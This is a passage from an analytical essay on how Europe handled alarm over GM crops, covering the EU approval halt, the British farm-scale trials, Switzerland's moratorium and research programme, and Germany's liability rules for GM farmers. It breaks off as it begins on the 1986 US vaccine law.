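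The EU told the panel there had never been a moratorium. It said it had no general position on GM products and assessed each on its merits. Genetic modification could cause allergies, spread antibiotic resistance or harm wildlife, and some of these effects might be irreversible once the organism was in the environment. Researchers had only begun to identify the problems, and long-term effects were largely unknown. The old directive also lacked common standards for assessing risk, so officials had asked companies early for information that the new law would require. The EU blamed part of the delay on the companies, which had sent incomplete files, answered slowly or withdrawn for commercial reasons. It said it did not want to impose its caution on other countries and objected to them imposing their approach on Europe.

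The panel rejected the denial, which is hard to reconcile with the declarations of 1999. The case for taking time is stronger. *European Communities* (Howse and Horn, 2009) describes the halt as a political decision to approve nothing until governments had agreed a more rigorous system. *Consumer fear cancels European GM research* (Hellemans) reports that in December 2001, 86 per cent of those surveyed in the fifteen member states said companies should introduce GM food only if it was proven safe. Gaskell found people asking why anyone was rushing if scientists were still uncertain. They also resented having no choice, because shops sold GM food without a label. On this view, the halt gave Europeans time to obtain rules they had reason to want, whatever the research found.

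American industry groups estimated that the delay in approvals cost US exporters about $300 million a year, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de facto GM moratorium*, although exporters had an interest in a high figure.

### Growing crops after 2004

Once approvals resumed, the EU mostly approved GM products for import. By February 2006 the Commission could cite more than 30 approved GM food and feed products, according to CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal* (2006). Cultivation hardly recovered, and by 2015 the only GM crop on European farms was MON810, an insect-resistant maize that the EU had approved in April 1998, just before the halt.

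In 2015 the EU gave member states the right to forbid the growing of an approved GM crop for reasons other than safety, such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. Within the year, 19 of the 28 member states used it for all or part of their territory. These governments no longer had to claim that a crop was dangerous, so they could ban it even if there was evidence that it was safe.

In 2026 the EU loosened its rules for some gene-edited plants. The European Parliament approved the law without amending the text that governments had agreed (Council of the EU, *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading*, 2026). The law entered into force on 16 July, but most of it will apply only after a two-year preparation period (Brunton, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*, 2026).

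The law has two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of genetic changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and regulators will treat them much like conventional plants. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes and any that tolerate herbicides. Governments can still ban growing category 2 plants, according to the Fresh Produce Consortium's *European Parliament Approves New Genomic Techniques* (2026). Inf'OGM (2026), a French news site critical of GM organisms, objects that category 1 plants will escape risk assessment, monitoring and national bans, and that most of the new plants will fall into category 1.

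### What the EU's research found

The EU began funding research on GM safety in 1982, long before the trigger events. Between 1985 and 2000 it spent about €70 million on 81 projects involving more than 400 research teams. For the next decade, the European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (2010) lists 50 projects with total funding of about €200 million. Average spending rose from less than €5 million a year to about €20 million.

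The Commission says it started this work in response to concerns among policymakers and the public. Alarm probably helped increase the budget, though the EU's overall research spending was growing too. The second total covers much more than safety research. Of the 50 projects, 21 come under environmental impact, ten under food safety, ten under risk management, policy and communication, and nine under new materials and fuels. The last group includes work on rubber plants, vaccines grown in plants and poplars for energy. Even under environmental impact, some teams were developing better crops, such as wheat that uses nitrogen more efficiently.

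Still, scientists did a good deal of safety research. They studied how Bt crops affected pollinators and the natural enemies of pests, whether genes could pass from GM food to bacteria in the human gut, and how to detect unintended changes in a modified plant. One project, Transcontainer, did hazard-reducing research on biological ways to keep the genes of GM plants from spreading.

The Commission's main conclusion from more than 130 projects over 25 years was that GM organisms "are not per se more risky than e.g. conventional plant breeding technologies". This conclusion is about the method, and a particular crop might still be harmful, which is why the EU assesses each one separately.

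The conclusion had little effect on approvals, partly because the Commission ordered the studies but national ministers cast the votes. Some ministers had made approval conditional on labels and traceability, and others had demanded proof that no study could give. The public's objections also went beyond safety. In 1999, 90 per cent of opponents of GM food and half of its supporters told Gaskell's interviewers that it threatened the natural order.

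Shoppers also saw little benefit in GM food, and Gaskell called this lack of benefit its "Achilles heel". In the previous section's invented example, when the gain from a safe technology is 10, a study is worth ordering only if the chance of harm is no more than 50 per cent. Cutting the gain to 1 lowers that limit to about 9 per cent. When people expect almost no benefit from a product, even a fairly reliable study may not persuade them to accept a small risk.

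Public opinion did not improve steadily as the results came in, either. In ten of the fifteen older member states, opponents made up a larger share of the decided public in 2005 than in 1999. Gaskell and colleagues concluded that the new rules had also done little to reduce public anxiety.

### Who carried out the research

Critics argue that the EU's later projects deserved little trust. In *The impact of industry on publicly-funded risk research projects*, written for Testbiotech, a German organisation critical of genetic engineering, Bauer-Panskus and Then (2015) examined six projects that began between 2011 and 2014 and received about €20 million. They found that five of the six coordinators had strong ties to bodies that biotechnology companies supported, chiefly the International Life Sciences Institute, whose members included Monsanto and Bayer.

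Their main concern was a dispute over animal feeding trials. The EU had recently made a 90-day trial compulsory for new GM plants, and the Commission had committed to reviewing the law in light of a project called GRACE, whose researchers fed MON810 maize to rats for 90 days and for a year. According to Bauer-Panskus and Then, several GRACE experts repeatedly said that compulsory trials were unnecessary, and seemed to have held this view from the start.

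A related project, G-TwYST, responded to a 2012 study in which the French scientist Gilles-Éric Séralini reported more tumours in rats that had eaten NK603, a herbicide-resistant maize, for two years. The European Food Safety Authority judged the study flawed, and the journal withdrew it, although another journal republished it in 2014. The EU then paid G-TwYST €3 million to run its own trials of the same maize, lasting up to two years. In 2019 its researchers reported no adverse effects. Bauer-Panskus and Then had already objected that the project's coordinator, Pablo Steinberg, had close links with ILSI.

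These ties are a legitimate concern, and the Food Safety Authority itself had ruled in 2012 that ILSI experts could not chair its scientific groups. But the charge concerns the coordinators, not everyone who ran the experiments, and it does not cover the 130 earlier projects. Testbiotech was also not neutral, since it wanted the EU to stop authorising GM plants. The American National Academies committee, which worked separately from these projects, was similarly reassuring about health.

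The criticism is stronger against researchers' judgements, such as whether companies should have to run feeding trials at all, than against measurements that other laboratories can repeat. Bauer-Panskus and Then proposed that environmental and consumer groups help select projects from the beginning. This might have made the same results more persuasive to people who distrusted the industry.

### Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations

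The British government ran trials with a narrower aim than the EU's programmes, testing whether growing herbicide-resistant GM crops would leave less wildlife on farms than growing conventional ones. Companies agreed not to grow the crops commercially in Britain until the trials were finished, so the research came before the decision on commercial growing.

Researchers used about 60 fields each for beet, maize and spring oilseed rape. GMWatch's *GM crops harmful to wildlife / Farm Scale Evaluations published* (2003), a reprint of a press release, describes how the researchers split every field in two. One half had a conventional variety, which the farmer managed as usual, and the other had a GM variety and the herbicide that went with it. Comparing halves of the same field reduced the influence of soil, weather and the individual farmer. The trials lasted three years, and a Royal Society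 journal published the peer-reviewed results in October 2003.

In the trials, conventional beet and oilseed rape were better for wildlife than the GM varieties, but GM maize was less harmful to many groups of wildlife than conventional maize, according to Times Higher Education's *Largest ever GM crop trials deliver inconclusive results* (2003). The differences came from the weedkillers used with each crop. Those used on GM beet and rape killed more of the weeds that insects and birds feed on. SCRI, a Scottish crop research institute whose scientists took part, warned that these two GM crops would speed up the loss of wild plants and animals from farmland.

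Because the results were mixed, commentators could use them to support opposite conclusions. Times Higher Education reported that the trials had failed to show whether the technology was better or worse for the environment. Lim (2003), in *GM Crops Harm Wildlife*, considered the results conclusive proof that two crops did damage. She also criticised the design as a compromise, because the researchers had not studied the spread of genes to other plants or the emergence of resistant weeds. These omissions do limit what the trials can show, but the trials answered the question they addressed.

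The government sent the results to its statutory advisers, according to *Farm scale evaluation results* (2003), a news release from DEFRA, the environment ministry. In March 2004 the government decided to oppose growing GM beet and oilseed rape as managed in the trials, and to accept GM maize with conditions. Within weeks Bayer, the maker of the maize, withdrew it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Farmers in Britain therefore grew none of the three crops commercially.

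Here the research did change policy, with findings against two crops and in favour of one, maize. The government had agreed in advance to wait for the results, and the study tested specific crops under realistic conditions. Despite the favourable finding, the company did not sell the maize.

### Field trials and cancelled projects

The EU halt applied to selling GM products and growing them commercially, but field trials remained legal. Testbiotech's *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026) explains that these are temporary plantings for which regulators set conditions on time and place. Even so, companies and universities ran far fewer of them.

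Researchers notified the authorities of 1,687 trials of GM plants between 1991 and 2001, according to *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (2004), a paper by researchers working with the EU's Joint Research Centre. New notifications fell by 76 per cent, from a peak of 254 in 1998 to 61 in 2001, and about 33 were expected in 2002. The United States had between 900 and 1,100 a year. These figures come from GMWatch's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, a reprint of a *Nature Biotechnology* article.

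The Joint Research Centre also surveyed companies and research institutions, and found that two-thirds of the large agricultural companies had cancelled at least one GM project in the same period. Respondents most often blamed the unclear legal situation, low public acceptance and an uncertain market. About 22 per cent gave legal uncertainty, much of it due to the halt, as their main reason, according to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*.

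The survey can't separate the effect of the halt from that of the public opposition behind it. A company with nowhere to sell a crop had little reason to test it, even if approval was certain to come eventually. Protesters also made field trials riskier by destroying the crops. In October 2001 a British court ruled that the authorities could not use public order laws against people who destroyed trial crops when nobody else was in the field to feel threatened.

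Multinational companies ran 65 per cent of the trials, and small and medium-sized firms only 6 per cent. Much of the lost work was therefore probably product development, while EU spending on safety research was rising. But safety researchers also had fewer new crops to study in European fields.

Field trials recovered for a while after approvals resumed, with more than 100 applications in 2009. They then declined again, and by May 2012 researchers had submitted only 41 applications that year, according to All About Feed's *European GM crop area diminishes* (2012). The main exception was Spain, where large companies still ran a series of trials and opponents of GM food had remained a minority in all the surveys.

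## Switzerland: a moratorium with a research programme attached

Switzerland, which is outside the EU, tied its halt to research more closely than the EU did. Five days after voters approved a moratorium on growing GM crops, the government launched a research programme, and planners scheduled an interim report for the year before the moratorium was due to end. The Swiss case is therefore close to a direct test of whether combining a halt with safety research leads to a decision based on the results.

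### The vote of 2005

Swiss citizens who collect 100,000 valid signatures can force a national vote on changing the constitution. Campaigners for GM-free farming handed in 120,824 in September 2003, according to the Schweizerische Bundeskanzlei's *Eidgenössische Volksinitiative «für Lebensmittel aus gentechnikfreier Landwirtschaft»*. On 27 November 2005, 55.67 per cent of voters and every canton accepted the proposal, one of the few such initiatives to succeed, according to SAG (2025), an alliance opposed to GM farming.

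The five-year moratorium also barred farmers from using GM animals to produce food, but it let researchers sow GM seed under strict controls. Companies could apply to sell GM food and animal feed, and the authorities have so far approved one GM soya and three GM maize strains, according to SECB. Most supporters of the moratorium, like its opponents, wanted research to continue so that voters and politicians could make a better-informed choice afterwards (Bernauer, Tribaldos and colleagues, 2011, *Government regulation and public opposition create high additional costs for field trials*).

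Getting permission for a trial was slow even before the vote. In January 2001, ETH Zurich, a federal university, submitted a revised application to plant GM wheat, but appeals delayed sowing until March 2004, according to the legal article *Bleak Prospects for Research in GMP in Switzerland* (2012). Swiss researchers had run only two other field trials of GM plants by then, in 1991 and 1992.

### National Research Programme 59

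The government gave the Swiss National Science Foundation 12 million francs for the programme, a small sum compared with the EU's spending on GM research. The foundation funded about 30 projects between 2007 and 2011. Its plan set aside half the money for biology, ecology and health, and about a fifth for social, economic and ethical questions. The rest went to approval procedures, reviews of existing studies, and communication with politicians and the public.

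Only part of the programme was safety research. In its plan, the Swiss National Science Foundation noted that earlier programmes had concentrated on risks, and it invited scientists to look for benefits to Swiss farming as well. Researchers worked with existing GM plants because there was no time to develop new ones.

Politicians were due to decide in 2009 or 2010 whether to end the moratorium, and many voters on both sides had said they needed more knowledge by then. The foundation therefore planned the interim report for autumn 2009. Because field trials could not start before spring 2008, the report could use data from at most two growing seasons. The planners warned that they could not afford comprehensive clinical studies of health effects, and that research abroad suggested only large-scale studies would reveal real ecological effects.

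The main field experiment tested wheat genetically modified to resist powdery mildew, a fungal disease. Scientists wanted to know whether the resistance seen in the laboratory would also work outdoors, whether the wheat would grow less well, and whether it would affect other plants and harmless organisms. Planting began in 2008 at Reckenholz, near Zurich. A second trial at Pully, near Lausanne, started a year late because opponents challenged the permit in court, and the ruling against them came too late for sowing in 2008. Even in 2010, the GM wheat at both sites together covered only about a tenth of a hectare.

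### The attack of June 2008 and the cost of the trials

In June 2008, radical opponents of GM crops attacked the Reckenholz site and damaged a major part of the trial. The field then had a single fence, permanent video surveillance and a guard at night and on weekends. Afterwards the organisers built two fences three metres apart, with barbed wire and a motion sensor, and kept a guard with a trained dog on site around the clock during the growing season. At Pully, attackers tried to spray herbicide over the fences in 2009 and again in 2010, but did no damage. The science foundation initially granted €730,000 for security and for coordinating the wheat project. After the 2008 attack, the government added €1.46 million for security.

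Bernauer and colleagues tried to measure how much regulation and public opposition had added to the cost of the two trials. They could not make the ideal comparison, with identical trials in a country without either, so they went through the spending from preparation to dismantling and picked out the costs that very probably would not have arisen otherwise.

| Extra cost | Per euro spent on the research itself | Main items |
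|---|---|---|
| Security | €0.78 | Fences, surveillance, guards |
| Biosafety | €0.31 | Bird nets, safety distances, tests for cross-pollination, special harvesting |
| Government supervision | €0.17 | Officials' work on applications and monitoring |
| Total | €1.26 | |

The trials therefore cost more than twice as much as they would have without regulation and opposition. Over 60 per cent of the extra money went on protecting the plants from vandals, which added nothing to scientists' knowledge of the wheat's safety. The environment office also required the seed to be produced in a greenhouse, which cost about €100,000. Growing it in an ordinary field would have cost at most about €3,700.

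The estimate leaves out several costs that were hard to measure, including public information events, translation, police advice and the work of most other government agencies. It also omits about €183,000 of damage from the 2008 attack, because some scientists decided not to repeat the lost season. For these reasons Bernauer and colleagues consider their figures conservative.

Other choices push the figure up. The researchers compare costs with those in a country that has no regulation at all, which they admit is artificial and perhaps undesirable. Some of the "extra" money paid for safety research. At Reckenholz the largest biosafety expense was testing how far the GM wheat crossed with other wheat, at about €58,000 a year out of €99,000. The researchers also could not separate the cost of regulation from the cost of opposition. For example, Swiss rules require the authorities to publish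 a trial's exact location, which makes the trial easier to attack and so more expensive to guard.

The researchers also had a stake in the subject. The programme supported their study, Bernauer was the science foundation's delegate to the programme, and two of the four worked for Agroscope, the federal agricultural research institute that hosted the trials. But they based the largest item, security, on actual spending, and an ordinary wheat field would probably not have needed guard dogs.

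### The protected site

Bernauer and colleagues thought further trials in Switzerland were unlikely unless costs fell. They proposed a permanent protected site for all publicly funded researchers, so that each new project would not have to pay for its own fences. Building one or more such sites would cost an estimated €730,000 to €1.46 million. *Bleak Prospects for Research in GMP in Switzerland* made the same recommendation on legal grounds, arguing that the rules meant to protect the public from GM crops also hampered the freedom to study them.

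Agroscope opened a protected site at Reckenholz in 2014. The publicly funded site has a fence, an alarm system and round-the-clock guards. According to Agroscope's *Site for Field Trials of Genetically Modified Plants* (2025), Swiss researchers have since used it to test wheat, barley, maize, potatoes and apple trees.

SAG (2025) complains that the site costs about 750,000 francs a year and has produced no results for biosafety or Swiss farming. If the cost was the same every year, the site had cost about 9 million francs by the end of 2025, equal to three-quarters of the whole research programme's budget. The complaint about biosafety has some force, since most of the trials Agroscope lists mainly tested disease resistance or yield, which is useful to plant breeders but mostly not safety research. Agroscope says researchers at the site also study the risks of GM plants and how they behave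 in the environment.

### What the programme found and what it left out

The science foundation published the final report in August 2012. The environmental projects found no identifiable harm to beneficial organisms, microorganisms or soil fertility, and three reviews covering more than 1,000 international studies reached similar conclusions. Bernauer told reporters that the programme "did not reveal any risk for human health or the environment", according to TagesWoche. Where other studies had found damage from GM crops, the researchers blamed farming practices such as monoculture rather than genetic engineering.

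The economic results were less encouraging for supporters of GM crops. Existing varieties offered Swiss farmers only a modest profit, though this could change if pests got worse or breeders combined several useful traits in one plant. One project found that the cost of keeping GM and conventional crops apart would cancel out any gain. The final report called that cost low compared with the total cost of production, but the expected gain was also small. Only a quarter of consumers said they would consider buying GM food, but 80 per cent wanted to be free to choose.

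The programme produced less evidence on health than on the environment. For health, its scientists reviewed existing studies and did no experiments of their own, according to TagesWoche's *Scientists’ findings don’t satisfy politicians*. The programme acknowledged on its website that it had not funded work on long-term effects on people or animals "due to lack of time and financial means", as quoted in Informationsdienst Gentechnik's *Swiss GMO study based on industry data* (2012). Greenpeace objected that the studies reviewed were too short to detect slow harm and that industry had often paid for them. Informationsdienst Gentechnik, a German service critical of GM crops, added that the reviews had relied on industry-linked sources, including ILSI, the company-backed institute also involved in the dispute over EU research.

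These criticisms apply more to the reviews than to the Swiss experiments, whose plant material all came from public or university laboratories. The experiments' small scale is a more serious limit. Finding no harm on a tenth of a hectare is reassuring about that wheat in those fields, but the planners themselves said it could not show what would happen if farmers grew GM crops across the country.

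### Extensions before and after the results

The government proposed extending the moratorium before the findings were in. In May 2008, when the first trial had only just begun, the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, decided to ask for more time, and in July 2009 it formally proposed a further three years. It wanted time for the programme to finish, for the results to be put into practice, and for rules to be written on keeping GM and other crops apart. It also said that neither farmers nor consumers urgently needed GM organisms in food. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009), every canton supported the extension, as did farmers', consumer and environmental organisations, while researchers and some business groups opposed it.

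The first reason was fair, because the final report was not due until 2012. But the Council named no finding that would lead it to lift the moratorium. Britain's government had at least agreed to wait for trials of three particular crops, and then decided on each. The Swiss parliament approved the extension in 2010, and the moratorium continued until November 2013.

In February 2012, six months before the final report, the farmer and member of parliament Markus Ritter proposed keeping the moratorium until 2017. In the lower house, 121 of the 200 members backed him, so most had taken a position before they could read the results. The report's reassuring findings evidently changed few minds. After it came out, the government was still willing to accept his motion, and a newspaper survey found that even parliamentary leaders on the right favoured it.

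Farmers were important to this outcome, and safety was only one of their concerns. In Swissinfo's *Farmers say Switzerland isn't ready for GM plants*, Bernard Nicod of the Swiss Farmers' Association said that farmers did not oppose genetic engineering in principle, but that no business would want to produce something its customers rejected. He also worried about depending on one or two large seed companies, liability for contamination, and losing the reputation that helped Swiss products compete with cheaper imports. He said the programme had ignored the cost of separating crops, although at least one project had studied it. He doubted that the researchers had looked widely enough to rule out environmental harm, and wanted the research to continue.

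Industry groups, including the Swiss Biotech Association, said that another extension would harm innovation and that GM and conventional crops could coexist at little extra cost. SAG accused the researchers of playing down the risks and argued that the moratorium helped Swiss farmers sell abroad.

Politicians could have accepted all of the research findings and still reasonably kept the moratorium. The researchers had found that GM crops posed little risk, but also offered little profit and had few willing customers, so there was little to gain from lifting the moratorium. The low benefit was partly a result of the ban itself, because breeders had little reason to develop GM crops for Swiss conditions while farmers could not grow them.

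Parliament later extended the moratorium to 2021 and then to the end of 2025. When the Federal Council proposed the second extension, it said there was still no political consensus on lifting the moratorium and regulating GM crops. It also said newer methods could help make farming sustainable but could bring new risks.

### New breeding methods and the law still to come

Those newer methods include gene editing, which can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. Swiss law treats edited plants as genetically modified, so the moratorium covers them. In 2021 the two chambers of parliament disagreed over how to treat edited plants without foreign genes. They agreed to extend the moratorium without exempting these plants while the government drafted risk-based approval rules, according to naturalsciences.ch's *Regulation of New Genomic Techniques*.

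The government missed its mid-2024 deadline and put a draft Breeding Technologies Act out for consultation in April 2025. Because the law would not be ready in time, parliament had to extend the moratorium again. A committee of the lower house proposed two more years, but the government asked for five, and parliament approved five in June 2025. Swissinfo reported no votes against and two abstentions in the upper house. The moratorium now lasts until the end of 2030, twenty years after voters had expected it to end.

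The draft act would cover edited plants without foreign genes, but only if they offer added value for farming, the environment or consumers, so proof of safety would not be enough. Each plant would need an environmental risk assessment, either in Switzerland or abroad, and consumers would have to be able to recognise the products. The EU's new law is looser for many edited plants.

Industry finds the draft too strict. In *New breeding methods* (2026), scienceindustries, the association of Swiss chemical and pharmaceutical companies, argued that the draft would in effect make the new methods unusable in Switzerland. In June 2026 it urged the government to amend the bill and bring it forward. In EFBS (2025), the federal biosafety committee also feared that the draft would make nothing easier in practice, and wanted Switzerland to align its rules with the EU's. Farmers have also become more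 open to the new methods. In SBV (2025), its response to the draft, the farmers' union asked for practical rules based on actual risk and wanted lawmakers to treat the methods as an opportunity. SAG rejected the draft, arguing that it would weaken precaution and consumer choice, and wanted edited plants to stay under the existing gene technology law.

Bruno Studer, a professor of plant breeding at ETH Zurich, argues in *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?* (2026) that people in the 1990s worried mainly about health and the environment, and now talk more about market concentration, patents, transparency and choice. Studer wants looser rules, but his opponents' arguments partly support his account. When Agroscope applied in December 2025 to test a potato with a gene from a related plant, SAG (2026) concluded that the trial was expensive and of no use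 to Switzerland. It objected that the potato was an industrial variety, mainly for chips, that resistant varieties already existed, and that the inserted gene was patented. A safety trial could not settle any of these objections. The shift is incomplete, though, because campaigners still demand rigorous risk assessment of edited plants.

In February 2026 opponents submitted a new popular initiative, "For GMO-free food". The federal authorities counted about 96,200 valid signatures, fewer than the 100,000 required and well below the 2003 total, and declared that it had failed. The shortfall is weak evidence of fading opposition, because the moratorium already protected what many opponents wanted. The campaigners say that local authorities had certified at least 5,000 more signatures and have filed a criminal complaint over the missing ones, according to Swissinfo's *Legal complaint after Swiss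 food safety initiative fails*.

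## Liability rules as a response to alarm

Switzerland stopped farmers from growing GM crops while scientists studied them. In November 2004 Germany's parliament left approved GM crops legal but made farmers who grew them compensate neighbours who lost sales because of them.

A rule like this works much like a ban if farmers expect to pay more than the crop earns them, or cannot insure against the largest claims. It gives farmers a reason to be careful if payments roughly match the damage and precautions are cheap. Payments between neighbours fund no research, but lawmakers can also collect the money as a levy and decide what it pays for. The same choice comes up in proposals to make AI developers liable.

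### Germany's Genetic Engineering Act

Germany already had strict liability for people working with unapproved GM organisms, mostly researchers and seed companies. Smyth and Kershen (2006) report in *Agricultural Biotechnology* that they had to pay for injuries and property damage up to a limit of 160 million marks. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens extended liability to farmers growing approved crops. Becker and Holm-Müller (2006) explain in *Das neue Gentechnikgesetz* that the opposition controlled the upper house, so the government put liability in a separate bill that did not need that chamber's consent. The rules took effect in February 2005.

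Under section 36a, farmers can claim compensation if GM pollen or seed from a neighbour's land means that they cannot sell a harvest, must label it as genetically modified, or can no longer use a label such as "organic" or "without genetic engineering". EU law requires the GM label when accidental GM content exceeds 0.9 per cent, but German organic associations allowed only 0.1 per cent. The GM farmer must pay even after following every official growing rule, and the compensation has no upper limit.

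The European Commission objected that protecting the voluntary "without genetic engineering" label undermined the EU's thresholds. The German government replied that this label differed from the EU's. Smyth and Kershen also found it unclear whether the clause covered farmers who had promised a buyer less GM content than the law allowed.

Under joint liability, a neighbour whose field receives pollen from several farms can claim the whole loss from any one of them if nobody can work out how much each farm contributed. Smyth and Kershen thought a claimant could win with very little evidence. Becker and Holm-Müller read the law as less generous to claimants, who would have to prove that the GM material came from next door if they could not show that their own seed was pure.

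Farmers must tell a federal office which GM crop they will plant, and where, at least three months before sowing. The office publishes the crop, location and size of each field in an online register. It withholds names and addresses except from people who show a justified interest. In 2008 parliament let neighbours waive their protection in writing. Neighbours also lose that protection if they do not answer a GM farmer's enquiry within a month.

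Scientists must register field trials three working days before the trials begin. Nobody may sell food containing an unapproved GM organism, so even a barely detectable trace from a trial can make a neighbour's harvest unsaleable. The researchers must then compensate the neighbour, even if they followed all the conditions of their permit. The same rules apply to risk assessment research and product development.

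### One farmer's expected cost

Some invented figures illustrate how these rules affect a farmer's decision. Suppose a farmer grows ten hectares of GM maize and earns €40 more per hectare than with ordinary maize, or €400 a year. The expected cost of a claim is its probability multiplied by the payment.

| Situation | Chance of a claim in a year | Payment | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
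| One conventional neighbour | 2% | €1,000 | €20 |
| The same neighbour near four GM farms, with this farmer paying the whole claim | 8% | €1,000 | €80 |
| One organic neighbour | 10% | €4,000 | €400 |
| A large neighbour who could lose a contract for GM-free maize | 0.5% | €50,000 | €250 |

The farmer still gains by growing GM maize beside the conventional neighbour. Joint liability quadruples the expected cost unless the farmer can recover the other farms' shares.

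Beside the organic neighbour, the expected payments use up the whole gain. But if a strip of ordinary maize along the boundary costs €100 a year and cuts the chance of a claim to 2 per cent, the expected payment falls to €80 and the farmer keeps €220 of the gain. Liability then leads the farmer to take a precaution that is worth its cost. If no such precaution existed, liability would work as a ban.

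With the large neighbour, the average cost of €250 is less than the gain, but a single claim would wipe out 125 years of extra profit. Insurance could spread that risk, but German liability policies generally exclude damage caused by GM organisms, according to *On the Liability of Food Businesses for New Genetic Engineering* (Buchholz, 2024), a legal opinion for the trade association of GM-free food producers. A cautious farmer might therefore refuse a crop that would be profitable on average.

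### The economists' analysis

Plant breeders and Germany's academies of science said the liability rules would prevent commercial growing of GM crops. Becker and Holm-Müller, agricultural economists at the University of Bonn, concluded that the law was better than its reputation. Liability works best when people expect to pay as much as the damage they expect to cause. Without joint liability, GM farmers would pay too little, because many neighbours would never recover their losses when finding the source cost more than the claim was worth. With joint liability, some farmers might pay too much, especially those with large farms, who would be sued first because they could afford to pay.

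One proposed solution was for seed companies to take over the farmers' liability, on condition that farmers followed good practice. Every GM crop carries an identifiable marker, so a company could tell whether its own product was responsible. If the crop was worth growing once its full costs were counted, the company could cover claims and add the cost to the price of seed. Monsanto, which made the GM maize on sale, and a feed company had already offered something similar by buying maize from neighbouring fields at the price of conventional maize. This was cheap while GM maize was rare, because the buyers could mix the harvest with other maize to keep its GM content below the threshold.

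Becker and Holm-Müller found that guaranteed compensation gave conventional farmers no reason to avoid the problem themselves, even when they could do so more cheaply, for example by planting a different crop beside the GM field. They expected neighbours to make deals in which the GM farmer paid for the change. They also thought that official growing rules, such as minimum distances between fields, would probably affect profits more than liability would.

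Those distances were in dispute. The ministry proposed keeping GM maize 1,000 metres from other maize. Smyth and Kershen report that in German trials in 2004, 20 metres was enough to keep neighbouring harvests below 0.9 per cent at all 27 sites. The government eventually required 150 metres from conventional maize and 300 metres from organic maize. So research informed the debate over precautions, although the rule-makers chose a much wider margin than the trials suggested.

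Denmark's 2004 law charged GM farmers a levy of 100 kroner per hectare each year for a fund to compensate neighbours, and the government could try to recover payments from the farmer responsible. A fixed fee is easier to plan for than an unlimited claim, but careful and careless farmers pay the same amount. The fund was not for research, and nobody in Denmark was growing GM crops commercially when it began.

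### The Constitutional Court's ruling

The state of Saxony-Anhalt challenged the law in April 2005. *Suit filed against German GM law* (Kienzlen) reports that the state's economics minister, Horst Rehberger, said the law discriminated against farmers growing approved crops and restricted science intolerably. The state also argued that publishing the location of fields encouraged people to destroy them, a problem Swiss researchers knew well.

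In November 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) upheld every clause. The judges reasoned that scientists could not yet determine the long-term consequences of genetic engineering, so parliament had a particular duty of care towards nature and future generations. They denied that the law singled out GM farmers. German landowners already owed neighbours compensation for some interference even when they were not at fault, and in the judges' view the law only spelled out how that rule applied to GM crops.

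The judges considered a compensation fund as an alternative, but the seed industry had refused to set up a voluntary one. A fund partly financed by the state would have made the public pay for damage that GM farmers caused, which the judges regarded as a subsidy for GM products. It would also have weakened the farmers' incentive to avoid damage.

The judges held that the register's aim of informing the public was legitimate in itself, and that the police and criminal courts should deal with vandals. They acknowledged that liability could influence which experiments scientists chose to do, and that research into the risks of GM crops served the public. But the same experiments could harm neighbours, perhaps irreversibly. They found parliament's belief that it could promote research under strict liability "defensible", a modest standard that did not require evidence that research was thriving.

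Defenders of the law shared much of this reasoning. Forum Recht (2012), a German law journal, argued that the ruling was neither a total ban nor unconditional permission, and that EU law would have forbidden either. It also stressed that long-term studies were lacking and that GM crops, unlike modified cells in a laboratory, grow in the open.

### Why nobody planted GM crops in 2013 and 2014

*Gentechnik in der Landwirtschaft* (2005), a legal opinion on the new law, reports that the German Farmers' Association considered growing GM crops an incalculable risk and advised every farmer against it. According to Dederer (2014), in *Genetic Technology and Food Security*, nobody in Germany planted GM crops outdoors in 2013 or 2014, either commercially or for research. Dederer, a law professor, links the association's advice to the strict liability rules and argues that German politicians used almost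 all the freedom EU law gave them to "strangle" GM growing.

However, the timing does not suggest that liability alone stopped cultivation in Germany. The area planted with MON810 maize grew from about 340 hectares in 2005, the first season under the new rules, to about 3,200 in 2008. In April 2009 the agriculture minister, Ilse Aigner, suspended its cultivation, citing new evidence of environmental harm. The government's biosafety commission reviewed the studies that July and saw no danger. Courts refused to lift the suspension while the case was pending. Monsanto later withdrew the case, so no court decided whether the suspension was justified.

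MON810 was the only GM crop that German farmers were growing commercially, so their liability hardly mattered after the suspension. Liability may have limited planting before then, even though the area planted had grown, since 3,200 hectares was still a tiny part of the country's maize. Spanish farmers grew about 79,000 hectares that year, but they also suffered more from the corn borer, the pest that MON810 resists, and faced less public opposition.

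Demand for GM crops was weak for reasons unrelated to the liability rule. In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF stopped developing GM crops for the European market, saying that most consumers, farmers and politicians in many parts of Europe did not accept them. Weak demand and vandalism also discouraged field trials, as they had elsewhere in Europe. To isolate the rule's effect, researchers would need a similar country with the same pest and public opinion but no liability rule.

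The new EU rules on gene editing could make German liability more important, because many edited plants will no longer need approval under GM law. Buchholz argued that, as German law stood in 2024, anyone who first marketed such a plant in Germany would be strictly liable for harm, including harm that no scientist could have foreseen. Approval normally removes that liability. A later legal opinion for the trade association VLOG (2026) argues that the EU rules leave national liability claims in place.

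### The international protocol on damage

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty on trade in living GM organisms, committed its members to try to write liability rules within four years. They took six, adopting the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol in October 2010. It came into force in March 2018.

The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol covers significant damage to biodiversity from genetically modified organisms, taking account of risks to human health, but not a farmer's lost sales. Governments must require whoever was in control of the organism to report the damage and take measures to limit or repair it. If that person fails to act, the government can do the work and recover the cost. Each country decides whether victims can sue, and may set exemptions and limits. The agreement created no compensation fund and no research programme. The United States, Canada and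 Argentina, among the largest growers of GM crops, are not parties to its parent treaty, the Cartagena Protocol.

### The US vaccine law of 1986

In the United States, alarm over the childhood vaccine against whooping cough, diphtheria and tetanus led Congress to protect manufacturers from lawsuits, compensate injured people through a levy and order safety research. In April 1982 a television documentary, *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, featured children whose parents believed the vaccine had damaged their brains. Parents organised, and many sued.

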